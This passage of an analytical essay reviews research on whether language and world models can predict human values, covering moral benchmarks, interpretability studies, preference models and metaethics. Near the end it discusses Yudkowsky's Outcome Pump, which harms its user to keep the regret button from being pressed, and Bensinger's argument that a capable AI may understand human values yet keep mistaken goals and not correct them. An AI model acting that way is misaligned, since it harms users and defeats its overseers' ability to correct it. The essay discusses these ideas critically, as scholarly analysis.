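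People can score 92.4% on a test with disputed answers because two people had checked every question and the researchers had settled any disagreements between them. People can also agree on the best of five options even when they would have done something else. Li and colleagues instead had annotators write down the visible facts, the reasons those facts give, and the actions those reasons support. When two annotators independently described the same 20 clips, their agreement was 0.81 for the list of reasonable actions but only 0.61 for the single action they would choose.

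Li and colleagues then gave twelve models the same task. Each model gets separate scores for its actions, its facts and how well it links reasons to the right actions, and the overall score is the cube root of their product. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give about 0.62, compared with an average of 0.7, so bad reasons lower the overall score more than they would lower an average. The models often proposed sensible actions and noticed the right facts, but they missed many other reasonable actions and often attached the wrong reasons. Seth Lazar acknowledges in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that he and his colleagues have no human score for comparison, so the test shows where the models are weak but not how far they are behind people.

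### Reasons as well as verdicts

Most tests of models' moral ability don't examine their reasons closely. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 evaluations of language models from 2020 to 2025. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 75% compared them with a supposedly correct answer. Only 48% asked for a justification, and only three tested whether a model could identify when it needed more information. Almost all used cases in which the morally relevant facts were already highlighted.

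MoReBench, a test from 2025, evaluates how models reason about dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote between 10 and 30 criteria for a good analysis, such as listing the people affected. An automated judge then checks a model's analysis against them. Leading models have scored between about 60% and 75%, which looks mediocre.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that the scores are low mainly because of how the test works. Zhu and Lazar had the models write criteria, as the philosophers had done. Lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points.

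Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's own rules, under which a criterion should describe something that most good answers would include and shouldn't depend on one line of argument. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria and rewrite the ones that failed, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. This changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

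This is good evidence that the original scores understate what models know, but it doesn't show that they reason as well as philosophers. More general criteria are easier to meet, so the scores were likely to rise whether or not the old criteria were unfair. AI models also decided which criteria were faulty and wrote the replacements. The list-writing task barely separates strong models from weak ones. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but scored only 54.1% when it had to write an analysis. Listing considerations is evidently much easier than combining them into an argument. Zhu and Lazar point out that nobody has measured how people would score on the analyses, so it isn't clear whether 60% is better or worse than human.

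Newer models seem to have overcome an earlier weakness in identifying the morally relevant features of a situation. Lazar describes an experiment in which models had to list these features for 1,000 written cases. They still listed much the same features when the researchers buried the cases in irrelevant detail or in a long chat. Lazar considers this ability basically solved for text, though he has also argued that whoever condenses a real situation into a few hundred words has already made most of the judgements about what matters. Noticing the right features also doesn't guarantee a sound verdict. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

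A model can also give acceptable answers one at a time and still rank values differently from people. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and twelve language models rank the same 140 moral statements, with room for only eight in the top group. Some models that resembled people overall differed greatly from them on particular kinds of value. But the models gave their own rankings rather than predicting people's, so they may know how people rank the statements even where their own rankings differ.

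### Inside the models

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and researchers can look for directions in the space of these lists that correspond to concepts. If morally good sentences tend to lie further along some direction than bad ones, the lists contain information about moral goodness that is easy to extract.

*Value Entanglement* used such directions, together with the models' own ratings, to test whether language models distinguish different kinds of goodness. The researchers described 17 good and bad actions, each in four versions with different amounts of bad grammar. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. For Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave −3.8 for grammar to a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.3 to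 a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water.

Qwen2.5 7B's estimates of economic value had a similar problem. The researchers mentioned a cheap or expensive object, such as a watch, in the background of each action. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with its moral ratings and only 0.24 with the real prices.

Moral information interfered with the same model's judgements of price much more than price interfered with its moral judgements. Its moral ratings had a 0.97 correlation with people's, regardless of grammar or price. Reversing the moral direction inside the model raised the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

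The commercial models in the study didn't confuse grammar with morality, so this failure is avoidable. But GPT-5.4 nano's economic ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with morality. A household robot with this fault might underestimate the price of a vase because somebody had used it as a weapon. Larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones, and models from the same family tended to behave alike, which suggests that training matters more than size.

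*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for differences in how small OLMo models represent kinds of moral concern. It used the six kinds from moral foundations theory in psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each kind, the paper identified the direction that best separated moral sentences from similar neutral ones. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The six moral directions had an average similarity of about 0.26 to one another, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. So the models distinguish between kinds of moral concern, but also represent something those kinds have in common.

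He then looked at dilemmas that set one concern against another. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. The direction for a dilemma was partly a combination of the directions for the two concerns, but most of it was specific to the conflict.

The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of these groups, but his test could hardly have confirmed them. Six values can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would come up by chance one time in ten.

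*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models learn to separate moral concepts during pretraining, in a way that matches how people label texts. This fits the finding that base models can label everyday moral claims without help. This separation shows that a model contains information about moral concepts, but the model may still fail to use it when predicting what someone will do.

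### Physical models and language models

The fourth step of the argument largely holds for physical world models. The evidence is indirect, because most of these models can't answer questions and so can't be given these tests. The vision-language models in Rezaei and colleagues' test usually identified the scene correctly but still chose the wrong action, so recognizing what is in a scene isn't enough to choose the right one. *MindWorldBench* found that video generators respond unreliably to changes in a person's mental state. Training them on more video of people may improve this.

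Visual information helps a model that already knows something about norms. On Rezaei and colleagues' test, GPT-4o scored 17.7% with no information about the scene, 21.0% with a written description and 39.8% with the video. Distances, glances and gestures affect what is appropriate, and the descriptions evidently left out much of this. A robot's model of norms therefore needs physical information as well as text.

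The fourth step, as stated, is too strong for language models. They have learned most everyday moral judgements and can list many considerations that philosophers find relevant. Their predictions are much weaker for particular people and for populations that write less online, and nobody has shown that current models can reliably infer a value from a person's choices. Whether this is good enough depends on the use. A language model in a household robot could predict that a guest will apologise for breaking a mug, but it could not predict that the mug belonged to the owner's father unless somebody told it.

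Some of these gaps shrink quickly when a model is shown real survey results. On a set of weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 alone predicted the results about as accurately as a sample of 31 respondents would. Adding twelve other models raised this number to 33, while showing Claude the real results of three other questions from the same survey raised it to 38.5. Showing it the results of half the survey raised the number to 50.5.

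## Does predicting values need its own data and architecture?

A language model predicts a survey's results better once it has seen half of them. This suggests that it lacked some facts about the population, which is a much smaller fault than lacking a whole ability. The fifth step of the argument for adding values to world models is the claim that existing models have the larger fault, because predicting values is distinct from what they can do and needs its own data and architecture.

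None of these three claims guarantees the others. Translating French and playing chess are distinct abilities, since many people can do only one. They also need different data, but a single language model can learn both. Engineers may still have good reasons to build separate parts for jobs that one network could learn together. For example, LeCun's cost module keeps valuation separate from prediction so that engineers can fix some of the costs in advance.

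### What would show a distinct capability

Two abilities are distinct if either can be impaired while the other stays intact. Showing this in only one direction isn't enough. Suppose a single general ability, scored from 0 to 100, underlies both physics and psychology, and passing a physics test requires a score of 40 while passing a psychology test requires 60. Someone who scores 50 passes physics and fails psychology, which could be mistaken for a specific problem with psychology. But nobody could fail physics and pass psychology, so if we find some people who pass only physics and others who pass only psychology, a single ability can't explain the results.

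Distinct abilities may also improve at different rates as models grow or train on more data. A difference in rates is weaker evidence, because test scores can level off for other reasons, such as disagreement among the people who supplied the answers.

Finally, distinct abilities may use different internal mechanisms. Researchers can test this by switching off part of a network and seeing which abilities get worse. The separation is usually a matter of degree, because mechanisms can overlap.

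Whether predicting values is a distinct ability also depends on what we compare it with. It could be distinct from predicting how mugs fall without being distinct from predicting what people believe.

### Physics and psychology in people

Research has found some people who are worse at reasoning about physics than about psychology, and others with the opposite pattern, though it looked at psychology in general rather than values specifically. In *Dissociating intuitive physics from intuitive psychology*, Kamps, Julian and colleagues (2017) tested sixteen adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that severely impairs spatial abilities but affects social abilities much less. They matched each adult with a child of similar mental age. The adults were 24 on average and the children almost nine.

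Everyone took two tests based on six-second videos. In the physics test, they watched an unstable tower of blocks and predicted which way it would fall. In the psychology test, they watched a child playing with Lego and judged whether the child was alone or had a friend just out of view.

Fourteen of the sixteen adults did worse on the towers than on the Lego videos, while twelve of the sixteen children did better on the towers. The adults matched the children on the psychology test but did no better than four-year-olds on the physics test. The adults seem to have understood the task, because they were right 84% of the time about towers that would obviously fall one way.

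Earlier studies had found the opposite pattern in autistic people, who did worse than others at psychological tasks but as well or better at physical ones. Maróthi and Kéri (2014), in *Intuitive physics and intuitive psychology (“theory of mind”) in offspring of mothers*, found something similar in 28 children whose mothers had schizophrenia. These children did worse than others on the Eyes Test, which measures how well people recognise mental states, but not on physical problems once the researchers had corrected for IQ. Together, these studies are strong evidence against the idea that people use a single ability for both kinds of task, with physical tasks just demanding less of it.

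However, adults with Williams syndrome may have trouble with spatial reasoning rather than physical reasoning. Kamps and colleagues think this unlikely, because these adults usually perceive how shapes are arranged as well as matched children do. In *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics*, Mitko, Navarro-Cebrián and colleagues (2023) also found that people who do well on one physics task tend to do well on others, and that spatial reasoning doesn't explain this.

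Brain scans suggest a less complete separation. In *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects*, Maione and Liu (2026) found areas that responded more to dots bouncing like billiard balls than to dots chasing each other like people. These areas responded just as strongly to the extra effort of remembering eight grid locations instead of four. In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024) showed 49 adults surprising events, such as one solid object passing through another or a person ignoring a shortcut. One area responded mainly to physical surprises, but areas that deal with demanding tasks in general responded to both.

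People with Williams syndrome may not have intact social abilities either. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* describes them as having high social motivation but limited social cognition. Noticing that a child has company is also much easier than predicting how a woman will react when a guest breaks her father's mug.

None of these tests was about values or norms. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that stories about moral intentions activate the same brain region as stories about false beliefs. The evidence from people therefore supports a distinction between predicting objects and predicting people, but not a separate ability to predict values. Even if the brain had an area for values, a machine with a different structure and training might not need one.

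### How a preference model works

The most common AI system for predicting what people favour is the preference model, which learns from people's choices between two options. Engineers usually start with a language model and replace its last layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with one that gives a single score, r. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

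P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose someone asks what to do about a broken mug. Answer A explains which glue to use, and answer B recommends buying another mug. If the model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it predicts that people will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

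The training program adjusts the network to reduce the average log loss over many choices. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. If 90 out of 100 people prefer A, the scores should end up about 2.2 apart.

This is the formula for a noisily rational person choosing between cake and salad, with β set to 1. It therefore treats every choice as evidence of what the person wants, even a slip or a habit.

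A single score also leaves out who disagrees with whom. In the canteen where 60 out of 100 people objected to a friend joining the queue, a preference model would learn scores about 0.4 apart, but those scores wouldn't show that people in one office objected far more often than people in the other. Engineers could fix this by including each person's office in the input, which requires better data but no new architecture. The new output layer has only a few thousand weights, while the rest of the network has billions.

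### Which predictions improve with scale

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained preference models on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. In each pair, the model had to predict which answer had received more votes. The researchers used language models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, and tested them on three kinds of prediction:

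- Spotting bad answers that look good, such as a fluent reply that is off the topic or contains a false statement. Models of every size improved steadily with more training data.
- Identifying correct answers to questions about mathematics, programming and other subjects. The smallest model didn't improve on any of these tests. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, while the largest improved on all of them.
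- Predicting which answer human or AI judges liked better. No model improved with more data. Their errors soon levelled off or even increased.

With more data, large models got better at predicting which answer is right, but not at predicting which one people like. This difference suggests that predicting what people like is a distinct capability.

Style is part of the explanation. Early in training, a model correctly predicted voters' choices in 82% of pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. It gradually relied less on length, while some judges in the tests continued to favour long answers. After a correction for style, the largest model beat the mid-sized one on most of these tests, though additional training data still didn't help.

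Disagreement among the judges limits how well even a perfect model can do, but it doesn't explain why additional forum votes didn't help, because the models hadn't reached that limit. Suitable data still improved predictions. After training on 7,000 pairs from a different collection, a 72-billion-parameter model that had never seen the forum votes predicted 64.8% of users' choices in Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The same model reached 68.1% after training on another collection with 800,000 pairs.

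These results show that predicting what people like needs suitable data, but they don't show that predicting values takes a separate capability. A preference for short answers is hardly a deep value, and the experiments didn't test physical predictions. The same architecture learned all three kinds of prediction.

### What language models use to predict minds

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked directly for mechanisms shared by theory of mind and pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 language models, scores on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68. Theory of mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than general language ability did.

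Such a correlation could arise simply because some models are better at everything. The researchers therefore switched off parts of 20 models:

1. They gave a model pairs of stories that were similar except that only one required thinking about minds. In one story, Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out, and the model has to say where he will look for them. In another, a bus company changes its departure times, and the model has to say what the old printed timetable shows. Both involve out-of-date information, but a timetable has no beliefs.
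2. They recorded how strongly each unit in the network responded and selected the units with the largest differences between the stories, up to 1% of the total.
3. They set the output of these units to zero and tested the model again.
4. For comparison, they switched off the same number of units that had responded almost equally to both stories.

Switching off the selected units made the models worse at both theory of mind and pragmatics, but only slightly worse than switching off the comparison units did. On the scale of the study's statistical model, pragmatics fell by 0.30 with the selected units off and by about 0.23 with the comparison units off. The researchers also couldn't establish that pragmatics declined more than basic language skills did. They call the evidence for shared mechanisms suggestive, which seems right.

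Switching off the selected units also did similar damage to entity tracking, the ability to follow what happens to the objects in a text. This suggests that language models track Tom's belief about his keys partly with the same units they use to track the keys. If so, even predicting people and predicting things overlap somewhat, at least when both appear in a text.

The results for stories about moral responsibility were less clear. Switching off the units that responded to these stories did not hurt performance on theory of mind or pragmatics reliably more than switching off the comparison units. Perhaps the models handle moral responsibility separately, but the method may have picked out the wrong units. The same thing happened with stories about what speakers intend, which should have been closely related to pragmatics.

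Evidence from the human brain is also mixed. Tsvilodub and colleagues cite evidence that people use overlapping brain areas for theory of mind and pragmatics, but *Pragmatics partially segregated from Theory of Mind* reports that the two are partly separate.

### From single verdicts to lists of values

A preference model needs two options to compare, but people also judge single acts. Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), takes a short description of an act and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". The researchers built it by further training an existing language model on the moral judgements in Norm Bank. Its verdicts can change with context. For example, helping a friend gets a favourable verdict, but helping a friend spread false news does not.

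People agreed with 92.1% of Delphi's verdicts and 52.3% of those from GPT-3, a much larger language model without this training. Jiang and colleagues concluded that size alone doesn't give a language model human values. This would suggest that predicting values needs special data, but Alizadeh and colleagues later got base models to reproduce most of a sample of these judgements without any moral labels, so GPT-3 may have had more moral knowledge than its answers showed.

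A verdict also leaves out the considerations for and against an act. Suppose a guest breaks a mug and hides the pieces to spare its owner's feelings. Honesty counts against this and kindness counts for it, and someone who knows both can predict why two people might disagree. *Value Kaleidoscope*, by Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), describes a model that takes a description of an act and generates values, rights and duties that may bear on it. The model then estimates how relevant each one is and whether it supports or opposes the act.

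The training data consisted of 31,000 situations written by people and 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 listed for them. Human reviewers accepted 91% of what GPT-4 wrote. The finished model was smaller than GPT-4, but people who compared the two models' lists preferred the smaller model's. Special training evidently helped to organise and filter the values, rights and duties, but the knowledge in them came largely from a general language model.

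In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) go further and give values their own numerical representation. Their system turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts expressing similar values get similar lists. They started with a general model that already did this for meaning and trained it on texts sorted into hierarchies, in which a broad value branches into more specific ones. The trained model reproduced the order of these hierarchies over 20% better than the original.

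The researchers used a panel of seven language models for most of the sorting and asked people to settle the unresolved cases. They also used language models to measure how strongly a text expresses a value. When the models scored texts directly, they disagreed on whether the text supported or opposed the value in 48% of cases. When they ranked several texts against each other instead, this fell to 29%. The models apparently contained useful information about values, but comparisons extracted it more reliably than direct scores.

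An explicit profile of someone's values can also improve predictions. When Kim and colleagues gave such profiles to Phi-4, a small language model, its accuracy on the religion category of one set of survey questions rose from 44.5% to 58.9%. The profile added information to the prompt without changing the model's architecture.

### Preferences in place of values

Most research on aligning AI with human values doesn't try to represent values separately from preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review led by a researcher at Google, examined 94 papers on the subject. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% did not identify whose values they meant.

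Work on preferences was bound to dominate this sample, because the reviewers started from four well-known papers on training AI with human feedback and collected highly cited papers that referred to them. Some of their categories were also hard to apply. Two reviewers agreed 85.5% of the time about whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 53% of the time about whether its account of values was "thick", meaning tied to a social context. The lack of definitions probably extends beyond this sample. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), which covers 172 papers, also found that definitions of value alignment, where papers gave any, were diverse and often shallow.

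*Full-Stack Alignment* explains that preferences leave out the reasons behind people's choices. If someone puts a career before relationships, the preference looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from pressure by others. A preference can also record that someone ranks honesty above convenience, but not that they do so because honesty makes trust possible. Without the reason, a model has less information for predicting what the person would choose in a new case.

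Writing values down, as companies do when they give a chatbot a list of principles, also has problems. The words may be vague, and the format doesn't distinguish a value from a slogan. For example, a moderation system with a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority for using one they have reclaimed.

The proposed alternative, thick models of value, would give values and norms a definite structure. It aims to separate values from passing tastes and compulsions, represent values that people share as a group, and apply the reasons behind a value to new situations. One version records a value as the things a person pays attention to when making a choice that matters to them. For the woman with two mugs, the record might be that she notices which objects belonged to her father and wants to keep them because they remind her of him. A system could then predict that she will also want to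 keep his old radio, even if nobody has seen her choose between radios.

A model that predicts values could take in a conversation in which someone explains a choice and output a structured record that other systems could use. There is no standard way to train one. *Full-Stack Alignment* acknowledges that thick models of value are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

The criticism of preferences is convincing, but it doesn't establish that values need a new architecture. Ordinary prose can state reasons, and a language model can use them. To show that a structured record is better, researchers would have to give one system the record and another the same information in prose, then compare their predictions in unfamiliar situations. In Fei and Zhao's experiment, a structured state did slightly better than free-form notes, which suggests that structure may help a little.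 But the same language model produced both, so the gain didn't depend on a new kind of network.

### Models trained on human behaviour

Other developers train models on human behaviour in general. Centaur, a research model, learned from more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. According to Live Science's *New AI system can 'predict human behavior in any situation'*, it predicted behaviour with 64% accuracy. Centaur is a language model trained further on these choices, so it has its own data but not its own architecture.

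Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh summarise evidence that Centaur may not have learned how people think. On a memory test with lists of a certain length, it matched human answers better than specialised models did. But it could also repeat lists of up to 64 items perfectly, which ordinary people can't do, and it recalled each list either completely or not at all. It may therefore predict people's behaviour poorly in situations unlike the experiments it was trained on.

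There is less evidence for commercial models. The start-up millionways launched Thorsten-4, which it calls a "Large Psychology Model", in November 2026. It takes interviews, emails or calls and returns a profile of a person, including their motives and how they make decisions. The company reports 90% accuracy and says that psychologists annotated more than 35 million words for the research behind it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) points out that a convincing test would define the behaviour in advance, test the model on new people and show where it fails.

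The 90% figure means little without these details. If nine employees in ten stay in a job for a year, a program that predicts everyone will stay is also 90% accurate. Previous studies covering more than 85,000 people also give some reason for doubt, because the kinds of words people used explained only about 5% of the variation in how they described their own personalities.

### Does training add knowledge or draw it out?

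The main alternative to the fifth step is the view that general pretraining already supplies the knowledge needed to predict values, and further training only gets the model to use it. If so, a few examples should be almost enough, and examples about an unrelated subject should work nearly as well. If further training adds knowledge instead, more examples about the relevant people and subjects should continue to help.

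Some of Wang and colleagues' results favour the rival view. They trained one model on 800,000 pairs of answers from the mathematics section of StackExchange alone, and another on the same number of pairs from the whole site. The first predicted 62.9% of people's choices in Chatbot Arena and the second 62.8%. Votes on mathematics answers contain little information about what people want from a chatbot, so the first model must have got much of its ability from pretraining. But this may hold only for preferences that people have on every subject, such as a liking for clear and correct answers. A model could not learn from votes on mathematics answers whether Kenyans approve of a new law.

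Results from smaller collections of preferences support the same conclusion. Random guessing would correctly predict half of the choices in Chatbot Arena. Training on 7,000 pairs raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points and training on 800,000 pairs raised it by about 18, so the smaller collection provided roughly four-fifths of the larger one's gain. This comparison is only rough because the two collections also differed in quality.

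Other evidence shows that training can add knowledge. In Jiang and Sorensen's test with the World Values Survey, a small model learned from other people's answers which opinions go together, information that GPT-4o apparently lacked. A better prompt might have helped GPT-4o, but no method can extract a fact from a model that never received it.

The rival view also depends on what pretraining contains. Language models learn from text full of people apologising, complaining and calling each other selfish, which is data about values even though nobody collected it for that purpose. A model trained only on falling objects has no such knowledge to draw out, so the claim that predicting values needs its own data is right for purely physical models. Language models already have the right kind of data and mostly need more about particular people, less familiar communities and recent changes.

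The claim that predicting values needs its own architecture has much less support. Preference models, Delphi, the model in *Value Kaleidoscope* and Centaur all began as general language models. When Fei and Zhao made their system predict physical and mental changes separately, its score fell. A designer may still want a separate part for values, for example so that people can inspect and correct a household robot's record of what its owner cares about. This reason concerns oversight, and it would apply even if a single network predicted the owner's reactions just as well.

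A direct test would be to train two systems of the same size on the same recordings of people and objects, giving only one a separate part for values. Researchers would then compare them in homes neither had seen, including cases where two mugs look identical and only an earlier conversation reveals which one belonged to somebody's father.

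## Predicting values, judging rightly and acting well

Even if one of those two systems passed the test perfectly and could predict, in any home, what people would resent, forgive or forbid, its predictions wouldn't show whether their resentment was justified. A robot that used the system might also still stack the father's mug under the frying pan. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in dividing the problem of giving AI systems human values into two parts. The technical part is to make a system reliably do what we intend, and the normative part is to decide which values it ought to have. Predicting people's values perfectly would not by itself solve either part.

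### A perfect forecast of a slave-owning society

In South Carolina in 1860, the law protected slavery, and ministers and newspapers defended it. A perfect model of the state's white residents would have predicted that most approved of slavery and would turn against a neighbour who hid a fugitive. These predictions would have been accurate, but slavery was still wrong.

A model that covered everybody in South Carolina might have given a different result, because about 57% of the state's people were enslaved. But someone has to decide whose approval counts, and forecasting can't settle that. Counting everyone wouldn't help if only one person in ten were enslaved and nearly all the others approved of slavery. A language model trained on the state's books and newspapers would also have learned mostly from slave owners, because from 1834 state law forbade people to teach slaves to read or write.

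Training a model to predict opinions can penalise it for giving the morally right answer. Suppose 95% of the people in the data call slavery acceptable and the rest call it wrong. A model that gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.95 has an average log loss of about 0.2, the lowest possible. A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.99, because slavery is wrong, has a loss of about 4.4. Further training would push the second model's probabilities towards those of the first.

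### What would make a verdict correct?

Relativists hold that moral truth depends only on people's attitudes, so slavery can be right by one group's standards and wrong by another's. If so, a perfect normative world model would already contain every moral truth, and would only need to specify whose standards each verdict used. One objection is that relativism implies that an abolitionist in Charleston who said slavery was wrong was mistaken by the standards of white society there, and that there is no further sense in which those standards were worse than the abolitionist's.

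Expressivists also start from attitudes, but they think calling slavery wrong expresses opposition to it instead of describing anyone's standards. Someone can predict that other people will oppose slavery without opposing it themselves. On this view, a model would need attitudes of its own to make moral judgements, or at least something that played the same role in guiding its behaviour.

Other philosophers think the values that count are those people would endorse after learning the facts and thinking carefully. John Newton, the English clergyman who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships until 1754 and published a pamphlet against the slave trade in 1788. A perfect predictor could work out how any slave-owner's views would change if he had accurate information, listened to the people he had enslaved and took time to think. This view therefore requires more prediction, but about situations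 that may never happen, so nobody could check the results.

It also requires a definition of good reflection. Newton was already a committed Christian when he captained slave ships, and he condemned the trade publicly only decades later. A forecast of his opinion after ten years of reflection might differ from a forecast after forty years. Somebody has to choose the conditions for reflection, and a slave-owner could choose ones that left his opinions unchanged. If two people reflected equally well and still disagreed, defenders of this view would have to say whether either was right.

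Moral realists hold that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, just as the Earth went round the Sun when nearly everyone believed otherwise. If they are right, data about opinions can't correct a moral mistake that everyone makes. A model would need some other way to find out what is right, and philosophers disagree about what that could be. One possibility is to argue from the moral judgements that seem most secure. Abolitionists often argued against slavery from principles that slave-owners already accepted, such as treating others as they would want others to treat them. A language model could draw the same conclusion from these principles, but it would then be reasoning about what is right instead of forecasting what people will say. If Hume and Moore were right, it would also need at least one evaluative premise to start from.

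### Three questions about a burglary

Language models can already give different answers to moral questions and questions about behaviour. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes tests in which somebody witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The researchers asked six models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would, using 432 prompts for each question.

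All six models answered that reporting was right in the great majority of cases, but they predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the criminal was close to them. In a case where a best friend had broken into a house, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right but predicted that loyalty would stop people from doing it. The models' answers about what they would do themselves were closer to their moral judgments than to their predictions of what people would do.

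The paper is wrong to call this an inconsistency, because someone can consistently believe that people ought to report their friends and usually don't. The experiment also doesn't show that the predictions were accurate. As a check, the researchers asked four people whether each of 80 crimes should be reported, not whether witnesses do report them. And when a chatbot says it would report a burglary, that doesn't show that it would.

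### The genie that knows but doesn't care

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary machine called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever its user specifies. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from the building's centre, and the machine might achieve this by throwing her out. Adding a button for the user to press in case of regret doesn't help. The machine is set to avoid outcomes in which the user presses it, so a burning beam falls on the user before they can.

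It seems that a more intelligent machine would know what the user meant. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that it would know but might not care. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Programmers have to give a machine its first goals before it is intelligent enough to help them.
2. They don't fully understand human values, so those goals will probably contain mistakes.
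3. The machine may later become intelligent enough to understand what the programmers really wanted.
4. But it will decide whether to change its goals by consulting the goals it already has, and these may give it no reason to correct the mistakes.

MIRI's researchers compare this with people's relationship to evolution. We understand that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction, but this doesn't make us object to contraceptives.

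The argument shows that understanding human values isn't enough to make a machine act on them, but not that the machine will fail to do so. That depends on how its developers build it. Bensinger had in mind a machine that gets its goals first and learns about human values later. Developers of language models largely reverse this order. A model first learns about people's values from text, and further training then shapes how it behaves.

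### Barnett's claim and the replies

In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models should make people at MIRI more optimistic. His forum post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguishes three things an AI system might do: understand human values; give people usable verdicts on which outcomes are good, about as reliably as an ordinary person could; and care about those verdicts.

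Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, cared about them. But he pointed out that MIRI's researchers had also thought it would be hard to get usable verdicts on outcomes. Soares, for example, wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". GPT-4 could nearly give such verdicts, since anyone could describe an outcome and ask it whether that outcome was good.

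Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He worried about having to get all the complexity of human values into a system's preferences, which he thinks is much harder than getting it into the system's predictions. A commenter suggested that this task had become simpler, because programmers could just tell a system to ask GPT what is good. Another answered that telling it to phone a random stranger would be just as simple and wouldn't solve the problem. But a third commenter pointed out that a stranger would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system and follow its reasoning.

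Barnett's point about usable verdicts is convincing for ordinary cases, and the test results on everyday moral judgements support it. It is less reassuring for a system that searches for plans with high scores. Suppose a model approves one in every thousand harmful plans. That may be acceptable when a well-meaning person proposes the plans, but a program that tried a million harmful plans would find about a thousand that the model approved. A standard based on ordinary people's judgement also depends on the society. In Charleston in 1860, many ordinary people would have approved of returning a fugitive to slavery.

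### Do brain-damaged patients know but not care?

Some patients seem to show that a person can keep moral knowledge and lose the ability to act on it. The best-known modern case is EVR, who managed a building firm's accounts. After surgeons removed a brain tumour, he had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. His intelligence remained normal, but he ignored warnings from family and friends, invested all his savings with a man of questionable reputation, and went bankrupt. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* notes that EVR had followed social conventions for most of his life before he stopped. Greene and Haidt (2002) write that such patients keep their abstract social knowledge but show disastrous judgement in real life.

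However, EVR is not much like Bensinger's genie. Greene and Haidt say that such patients are more likely to hurt themselves than others. EVR could also spend hours choosing a restaurant, which is not a moral choice. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviews evidence that damage to this area can make people slightly less consistent even when they choose between ordinary goods. The problem may therefore be with making choices in general.

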